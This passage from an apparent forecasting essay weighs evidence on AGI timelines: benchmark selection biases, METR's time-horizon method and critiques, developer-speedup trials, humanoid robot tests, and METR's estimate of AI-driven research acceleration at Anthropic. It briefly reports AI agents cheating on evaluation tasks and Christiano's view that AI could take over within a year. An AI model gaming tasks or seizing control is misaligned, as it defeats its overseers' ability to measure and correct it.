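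2. Choice of run. Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on LM Arena before it launched Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the luckiest would be expected to score about two standard errors above its true level. (A standard error is the typical size of the random error in a score.)

3. Hidden human help. In Google's video, Gemini seems to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors from the hand movements alone. In fact Google had shown it all three gestures together and added a hint that this was a game. Some researchers do disclose such help. The mathematician Johannes Schmitt labelled every paragraph of one paper as human or AI work and linked to the prompts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*. Often the boundary is unclear even to the people involved.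 Epoch AI counts a problem as "solved by AI" only if the core ideas clearly came from the AI, and it rejected one case because an author said that drawing a sharp line would be practically impossible.

4. Test data seen in training. A model that has met the answers can score well by remembering them. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on FrontierMath, but outsiders had no way to check. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of such contamination across widely used tests. Unsolved problems are safer because no answer exists to leak, though partial ideas can. After OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, an academic suggested that the model may have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

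5. Undisclosed cost. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten major problems and put the cost of finding them at roughly $2,000, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That price covers the problems the model solved, and there were others that it failed to solve. The October release has a similar gap. OpenAI's average of three hours of computing per solution would become about 32 hours if every failed attempt had taken as long as a successful one. Cost matters for LEAP's definition of AGI, which has a price cap.

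6. Commercial timing. Alpöge posted the Riemann proof one day after Anthropic's shares began trading, according to Business Today's *167 year old maths puzzle*. He called the timing "horrible" and said that a cynical reading of it would be wrong. Mint reports that he had made the discovery on 15 November and then asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce it. Timing cannot make a proof false, but it can make progress look more sudden than it was. Rivalry has a similar effect. OpenAI says it turned its model on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one.

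The Riemann proof is unusually free of the first bias, because companies did not pick the problem to suit their models. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that people had been naming it for decades as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. Hidden failures on other problems don't weaken the evidence much either, because they wouldn't make this problem any easier.

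Even so, Mowshowitz says the proof mostly did not change his views, because earlier advances in mathematics had already convinced him. For example, OpenAI's October release included a major partial result on the same problem.

### From one skill to general ability

None of this shows whether success in mathematics brings AGI closer. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research from the 1960s onwards, describes the "first-step fallacy" as the belief that AI research moves along a continuum with human-level intelligence at its end, so that any improvement counts as progress towards it. His brother Stuart compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

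Dreyfus was thinking of researchers who, around 1970, built programs that could discuss and rearrange toy blocks and expected to extend them step by step to the real world. The programs lacked common sense, and more work on blocks did not provide it. By Bayes' rule, the early success was weak evidence about how much work remained, because it was about as likely whether or not a large obstacle lay ahead.

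The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once asked Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad wouldn't be AGI. Sanderson answered that it would be one more benchmark. In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel concedes that Sanderson was right. Models won gold in 2025 but still couldn't do most jobs.

Current systems remain uneven, partly because of how companies train them. A model can attempt a mathematics or programming problem many times, and the company can reward the attempts that an automatic checker accepts. Much other work has no such checker. Defector's *What Gets Left Out Of Math's New Era?* argues that AI ability depends heavily on whether a question has an easily checked answer. Physics fits this pattern because experiments have to decide between theories that are equally consistent on paper. Defector reports that an OpenAI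 researcher used 400 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) in a failed attempt at a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI had not yet had large effects on GDP or employment.

Still, some gaps have closed quickly. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt judged that the models could handle mathematics at about the level of a contest problem. He was speaking on an Epoch AI podcast whose title suggested that their mathematical ability could stay uneven for a long time. Alberto thinks that assessment was out of date by May. By August Litt had conceded a major bet about what AI could do in mathematics. According to Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes*, he wrote that the models still seemed unable to do certain kinds of high-quality research, but that he expected this to change soon.

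The breadth of these results is the strongest evidence that they are more than one narrow trick. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a whole year was four. Because the ranking depends on what mathematicians write about rather than what a company chose to announce, it removes much of the bias in which tasks get counted.

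The count is also evidence against Blumberg's objection that AI is mainly good at searching for counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Some people think that models succeed by combining ideas from the existing literature and still cannot make a truly new leap, which the count does not rule out. Noahpinion describes this view as possibly correct. The Riemann proof does not clearly refute it, because the argument builds on Stepanov's and a human supplied part of the substitute. But the objection matters less than it used to. If combining known ideas is enough to resolve a third of the most-discussed problems in mathematics, it may be enough for much other research.

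Solving problems in many areas of mathematics does not show that AI can do every kind of work. The same few models and training methods probably explain most of the 32 solved problems, so the solutions are not independent evidence about AGI. A forecaster who multiplied 32 likelihood ratios together would count the same fact many times.

The disagreement is now about which other tasks resemble mathematics. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything that can "definitely" be tested, including making AI better at making AI. That is plausible for much of AI research, where researchers can measure a program's speed and score a new model. It is less plausible for deciding which expensive experiment to run, and even less plausible for law or management, where a bad decision may take years to show.

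The mathematics results should therefore shorten forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher more than forecasts of AGI as LEAP defines it. Suppose a forecaster gives each a 20% chance of arriving by 2030. If the results are three times as likely when the superhuman researcher arrives by then as when it doesn't, that forecast rises to 43%. For LEAP's AGI, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 is easier to defend, and it raises the forecast only to 27%. A similar run of successes in work that can't be graded automatically would justify a higher ratio for AGI.

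## Tests and experiments run by outsiders

When outsiders run a test, the company can't pick the tasks or leave out the failed attempts. The outside measurement that forecasters use most is the time horizon from METR, the nonprofit that later assessed Anthropic. METR is mostly independent of the industry. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that philanthropies provide most of its money, but the major AI companies give it free computing credits. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a policy of publishing every estimate METR can stand behind once a model is public, though METR doesn't test every model.

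### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the AI completes at a stated success rate. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score. In the original set they ranged from one second to 16 hours of human work.
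2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses an expert's estimate.
3. It runs the AI about six times on each task. Reviewers then look for runs in which the AI cheated and correct the scores.
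4. It fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the AI's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve has the formula

p = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, H is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. These two points imply that b is about 0.58, which means that doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

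A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works alone. When AI agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. Their chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

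### From a horizon to a date

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 50% horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

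The horizon has also been growing faster. METR's original paper found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In the LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. According to Faisal, the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

Turning this trend into a date takes one more assumption, which is how long a horizon would count as AGI. The time remaining is then

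doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon).

The table starts from 40 hours on 20 November 2026.

| Horizon taken to count as AGI | Doublings needed | Date if it doubles every 3.6 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | July 2029 | February 2032 |

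METR's data cannot show which row is right, and the right column is also uncertain. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. But if AI speeds up AI research, the doubling time could shrink further.

Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% would add only 7 months to the dates in the faster column and 14 months to those in the slower one, if the ratio between the two horizons is the same today as it was for Claude Mythos Preview. That model, from early 2026, had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success and 4 hours at 80%, a difference of two doublings.

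Errors in the starting point also have a limited effect. If METR's figure were ten times too high, every date would be 3.3 doublings later, or one year at the faster pace and almost two at the slower. To justify a forecast of 2050 for AGI, a critic therefore has to show that the trend will slow sharply, or that a long horizon on METR's tasks would not amount to AGI. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued the second point in 2025, saying that people had wrongly read the original study as confirming AGI within five years.

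### Criticisms of the time horizon

Critics have attacked the number of long tasks, the people who set the human times, and the kind of work the tasks represent.

*How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range where leading models made most of their progress in 2025. In January 2026 METR released version 1.1, which added longer tasks, dropped flawed ones and put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days. The new set had 228 tasks, but *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that few of them were long. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which covers more than a year of progress at the recent pace.

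In March 2026, a METR researcher described a curve-fitting mistake that METR had just corrected. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and the researcher warned that results were becoming more sensitive to curve-fitting choices. By May, METR was labelling all measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues adds much longer tasks, but its title warns that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

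Witkin also disputes the human times, arguing in *Against the METR graph* that METR based its results on a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR says its times fit a new hire or a freelancer better than someone who knows the project. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* describes a small METR experiment in which outside programmers took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's code. The AI's results matched its time horizon only when METR used the outsiders' times.

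By that measure, a 40-hour horizon corresponds to two to eight hours of a maintainer's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The gap is wider at 80% success. Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents reach that rate only on internal tasks of about 16 minutes, while estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long. Familiarity with the project probably explains much of the difference at 50% success, but not all of it at 80%.

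The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. Witkin quotes METR's own paper, which lists ways the tasks differ from real work. A computer can score all the tasks, none involves dealing with other agents, and few punish mistakes or require the AI to use a scarce resource efficiently. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that the chart covers only software development, so it doesn't measure general intelligence.

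METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used a similar method to test whether the trend holds on other benchmarks, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential growth, though from very different starting points. Witkin replied in a comment at Transformer, which ran his article, that those benchmarks have many of the same flaws.

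Benchmarks with clear right answers are not independent checks on each other. Several of them together can show that the trend in AI performance extends beyond programming, but not that it extends to work without clear answers. METR has found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result and not just whether it passes automatic tests.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR tested models' judgement directly in November by asking them to design new AI evaluations and score philosophical arguments. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. Designing good experiments is a large part of what a superhuman AI researcher would have to do, so the first result is evidence against such a researcher arriving very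 early. The strength of that evidence depends on how quickly models improve, which a single result can't show.

In January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors stood by its core results but wrote for METR that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence does not fully support. That seems fair. The horizon has grown from seconds to days, and no plausible error in timing or sampling could produce a change that large. The chart is good evidence that AI is rapidly improving at well-defined computer work. It supports an early date for AGI only to the extent that other work follows the same trend.

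### METR's trials with working programmers

Unlike a benchmark, which measures what an AI can do alone, a trial can measure whether AI helps people do their jobs. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects. They picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, mostly ones they expected to take an hour or two, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for.

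Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Yet the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, and outside experts had also predicted a speed-up.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes at the time, so a reader of METR's chart might have expected AI to do a good share of such tasks unaided. But these developers knew their code well, which can make a person much faster, as METR's comparison of maintainers with outsiders shows. The trial is therefore weak evidence about programmers working on unfamiliar code, and it included no one doing AI research at a leading company.

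METR repeated the experiment with later tools and reported the results in February 2026. It estimated that AI changed task times by −18% (interval −38% to +9%) for developers who had taken part in the first trial and by −4% (interval −15% to +9%) for new recruits. Both estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include a slowdown.

The true benefit may be larger, because the data may leave out the developers and tasks that AI helps most. A developer who expects AI to cut a day's work to an hour has good reason to avoid a study that might forbid using it. Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's conclusion that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did a year earlier, but that the data are only very weak evidence of the size of the change. METR is changing the study's design.

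People's own estimates are much higher than anything the trials measured. In a METR survey published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR notes that its own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic employees put their speed-up as high as 12 times in informal polls in October, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

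The first trial gives a rough idea of how wrong such impressions can be. The developers thought AI had cut their time to 80% of what it would have been, but it had raised it to 119%, so they overestimated the speed-up by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing a reported threefold speed-up by 1.5 would leave a twofold one. Nobody knows whether the same correction applies to other people and newer tools, and it could easily be larger or smaller.

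If programmers would report a large speed-up whether or not they had one, the likelihood ratio of their reports is close to 1, and a forecaster should barely change their forecast in response. This applies equally to an enthusiastic engineer at an AI company and a survey respondent who has found a chatbot useful. METR wrote in 2025, when explaining how it presented the trial, that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust takeaway than the claim that AI slows developers down. The 2026 results support this, since the slowdown may already have disappeared.

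Changes in people's impressions could be more informative than the level of those impressions if their bias stays constant. METR's respondents said AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. But they gave both answers in the same survey, so the increase may partly reflect a belief that AI must have improved.

### Two tests of robots

HLMI and full automation of labor require machines that can do physical work, which neither time horizons nor programming trials measure. Two results from November 2026 are relevant to physical work.

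Google DeepMind ran the first test itself, with the carmaker Mercedes-Benz and the robot company Apptronik. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot using the Gemini Robotics 2.5 model worked on live production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car needed. It succeeded 96% of the time in what DeepMind called a pilot test.

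The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran the second test, which Laurente-Ticong describes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. Nine general-purpose language models each wrote code to direct the same simulated humanoid robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks, then attempted the tasks in rooms it had not seen. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

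The difference between 96% and 61% doesn't show which system is better, because DeepMind reported one job, for which the model had received extra training, while Artificial Analysis reported ten, including those at which every model failed. DeepMind's results for the previous version show how much the choice of task affects the success rate. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that, with five-fingered hands, the success rate was 92% for unscrewing a light bulb, 36% for screwing one in and 32% for a task with a dustpan.

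The Mercedes-Benz result shows that a robot controlled by AI can do a useful job in a working factory, with real lighting, wear and loose parts. But it is weak evidence for a forecast of HLMI. A forecaster might think the chance that a leading company would by now have found some factory task it could succeed at is 95% if HLMI is coming by 2040, and 85% if it isn't. That likelihood ratio of 1.1 would raise a 30% forecast to 32%.

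The failures in Artificial Analysis's tests are more informative. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher the models placed only five dishes in the rack. Astra did very well at crossing a warehouse, playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor. If it succeeded every time at those four tasks, it succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. Grasping was the main difficulty, and many manual jobs require it.

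These were general models, however, and specialised ones handle objects better. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes another benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra briefly came top because it excelled at tasks that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number. Specialised robot models were better at precise movements, and adding a couple of tasks that required them could have changed the ranking. Anthropic likewise found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly but can complete real tasks by supervising a controller trained for the purpose. The laundry result is therefore evidence about one way of building a robot, and combining the two kinds of model may work better.

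Repeating the same test on successive models can also show how fast they are improving, which a single demonstration cannot. On Artificial Analysis's scoring, which gives partial credit, GPT-6 Astra earned 46 points and GPT-6.2 Astra earned 71. Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 29 to 57.5 between versions 5.1 and 5.2. Forecasts for physical milestones should move earlier if later versions improve as quickly at grasping, but should move much less if the gains come only from navigation and planning.

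HLMI also has to be cheaper than human workers. Laurente-Ticong reports a separate experiment in which Astra controlled real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. Better control software, with no change to the model, raised its successes from five in ten attempts to ten in ten and cut the average AI cost per attempt from $164 to about $13. The median attempt still took four minutes, so the AI alone cost roughly $190 per hour of work.

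## Evidence from inside the companies

Outside tests measure what a model can do, but not whether it helps its maker build the next one faster. The company's own records are the best evidence on that. In 2026 Anthropic opened many of them to METR, which published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Most of the METR staff who worked on the estimate concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate covers "well-specified tasks", and METR is less sure that it holds for vaguer ones.

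### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's team had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held around 15 interviews and worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this kind of acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that they also saw scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's gains in algorithmic efficiency, and its training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. The interviews excluded some sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a few requests for data.

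In return, Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress. METR kept the right to state its main conclusions and to say which ones depended on missing evidence.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and risked giving other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

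Mowshowitz infers that the published argument is only the part METR was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. That may be so, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. The redactions do not bias METR's conclusion, since METR had seen the redacted evidence when it reached it, but they prevent anyone else from finding a mistake in that conclusion.

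### How METR arrived at "about twice"

METR's main published measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI developed. It turns results on many benchmarks into one score per model, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. In the method's simplest form, a model of ability a solves a problem of difficulty d with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a)).

A computer searches for the model abilities and benchmark difficulties that best fit all the results at once, so two models can be placed on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. hugobowne writes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

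To measure acceleration, analysts plot the scores against time, fit one straight line before a chosen date and another after it, and divide the second slope by the first. For Anthropic's models, METR found that the line after October 2025 was 1.9 times as steep as the one before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, 12 months bring as much progress as 23 months did before.

The interval reflects noise in the data but not the choice of method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable methods gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the first explanation accounted for the whole difference, Anthropic's true rate before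 October 2025 would have been about a third higher than METR measured.

The unreleased models also affect the ratio. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier Anthropic document put it at about 1.7, and that adding the newest internal models raised it to 1.9. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three such models finished training between July and October. Adding three points to the end of a trend that covers only a year can noticeably change its slope.

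Faster progress alone does not show that AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had thought a large acceleration unlikely, because research tends to yield diminishing returns and depends on ever more computing power. For one to happen anyway, some other input must have grown a great deal, and AI labour is the obvious candidate. METR guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, "perhaps" 80%, but thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025.

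The 80% figure is the least reliable number in the report. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and does little research entirely on its own. In interviews and surveys, they also said the newest internal model made them twice as productive as Mythos 5 had a few months earlier. METR has good reason to distrust such answers. In May, it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

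METR says its estimate of the acceleration could be too high or too low. It could be too high if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, if METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, or if the AECI's focus on checkable tasks skewed the estimate. It could be too low if some growth rates have risen again very recently, or if the index understates real-world effects, as it sometimes has. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information came in.

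### The AI Futures Project's response

Five days later the AI Futures Project published its new forecast. It needed the part of the acceleration due to AI, because its model simulates AI research speeding itself up. It arrived at 1.7. One simple way to get there is to take 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

Lifland and colleagues stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Research needs computing power as well as people, and faster employees still have to wait for their experiments to run. If progress grew with the square root of each input, employees would have to become 2.9 times as productive to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

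This was unlikely under the group's model. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the world was moving at 70–90% of the speed in AI 2027, the group's scenario of very rapid progress. METR's figures put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of that scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three authors', the model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November.

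The group revised the forecast by discarding most of the model's runs. Each run starts from a different set of assumptions, drawn from the authors' probability distributions, and produces a different history of AI progress. The group kept the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. In those runs, the median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027.

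Filtering the runs is a form of Bayesian updating. The full set of runs represents the forecast before seeing the evidence, and Bayes' rule weights each run by how likely the evidence would be if that run were true. Filtering gives a weight of 1 to every run that matches the evidence and 0 to the rest.

The group then added a second condition, that AI had been speeding up progress by 1.2 times in May. This moved the forecast later, because runs selected only for reaching 1.7 times in November tended to be accelerating faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 between May and November.

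The group compared the filtered model with simpler methods:

| Method | What it extends into the future | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | Runs that match 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste | The recent pace of AI progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing speed-up from each extra point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
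| Automation levels | Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Employees' own estimates of how much AI helps | Mid-2028 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run. Most of the simpler methods assume that automation will not speed up progress further, and that assumption makes their forecasts later. The group also cites a small model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which superintelligence is about a year away if software improvements alone can keep accelerating progress.

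The August version of the labour method, one example of such an extrapolation, forecast when an automated coder would arrive. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, a speedup factor of 2, and that the amount by which this factor exceeded 1 doubled every five months. He estimated that an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The excess therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, giving a forecast of May 2028.

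The five methods are not independent, which makes it less reassuring that their dates fall within about 18 months of each other. Nearly all rely on Anthropic's data, and several use the same index or the same staff surveys. For instance, if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, more than one of the dates is too early.

### How much rests on one estimate

The filter uses 1.7 as if METR had measured it exactly. The same arithmetic gives very different results with other figures that METR considers plausible. The 50% in the second row is an example of a lower share for AI.

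| Anthropic's pace relative to the past | Share of the increase due to AI | Pace due to AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.7 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 80% | 1.3 |
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 80% | 2.6 |

In the fourth row, AI speeds up progress in November by no more than the group's second condition assumes for May. A forecaster who filtered for that figure would learn little about whether 2027 is special.

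A better update would keep all the runs and weight them. Suppose 4% of runs are "fast", with AI speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times, and the rest are "slow". Suppose also that METR would have a 60% chance of reporting a doubling in a fast world and a 10% chance in a slow one. A reported doubling would then raise the odds of a fast world from 4:96 to 24:96, or from a probability of 4% to 20%. A hard filter would raise the probability to 100%. If the starting probability were 15%, the weighted update would raise it to 51%.

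Anyone who accepts these likelihoods and now thinks the fast world more likely than not must also think that 4% was too low. That is reasonable, because a model that gives only a 4% chance to what actually happens is probably wrong somewhere, and the authors have never treated this model's output as their whole forecast. But if the model is wrong, the few runs that match may do so for the wrong reasons, and the dates they produce deserve less trust.

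In the median model run that passes the first filter, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Yet when METR asked AI models to design new AI evaluations in November, its staff considered none of the results useful. McCandlish likewise says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Anthropic's best internal models may have better judgement than the ones METR tested. Otherwise, AI is speeding up research in a way that the forecasting model doesn't capture well, such as by doing a huge amount of ordinary work cheaply.

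Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake themselves by trying different settings and changing the model's structure. One of their leading candidates for the mistake concerns coding that is already close to the level of an automated coder. They call the analysis highly preliminary and say they reached no strong conclusions.

### Too late, too much, or not enough

Mowshowitz changed his forecast only slightly after reading METR's report. He points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. But AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's own team had not expected much acceleration either.

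In an earlier staff note, from July, METR used Anthropic's growing output of code to estimate how much AI helps the company's researchers. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and code output rises eightfold, a standard formula from economics implies that their overall productivity rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. A version in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code gives 2.3 to 2.7. Under the earlier assumption that labour and computing power contribute equally to progress, a factor of 2.8 for researchers would multiply the pace of progress by √2.8, or about 1.7.

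The match is partly luck. METR warned that AI-written code may be wordier than human code, so eight times as much code may represent less than eight times as much work. Still, a forecaster who did this calculation in July would have given 1.7 much more than a 4% chance.

In April, Anthropic's staff survey suggested that AI had made employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that, on one straightforward reading, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but technical staff who did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post called this very unlikely but said that believing it would radically shorten the author's timeline. People who distrusted the survey were probably right to do so, even though progress then turned out to be faster than they expected.

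Mowshowitz also thinks some people now go too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a real possibility. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if, without a deliberate slowdown, nobody had come close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, is more alarmed. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause. A takeover would also require AI systems to act against human wishes and succeed, so this is not strictly an AGI forecast, but it makes sense only if Christiano thinks very capable systems could exist by late 2027.

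Sceptics of the acceleration itself have mostly offered other explanations for Anthropic's scores. When an earlier jump prompted the same debate in spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered whether the cause was a fluke, a burst of extra computing power, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals. METR's work has weakened the first two explanations, because several more models have continued the steeper trend and training compute did not grow faster than before. Catching up remains plausible, and it fits both the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers and METR's worry about a slow early period. Todd has become less sceptical, and by November he was extrapolating Anthropic's automation data to nearly full automation of its research by the end of 2027.

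Anthropic may also have tuned its models to its internal benchmarks, a concern that Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised about the same earlier jump. Outsiders can't rule this out because most of the tests in the AECI are internal.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration across the industry on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models explain Anthropic's more recent acceleration less well, because they first appeared in 2024 and so should already have raised the earlier rate that METR compares with the last year's.

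### Google DeepMind and the rest of the field

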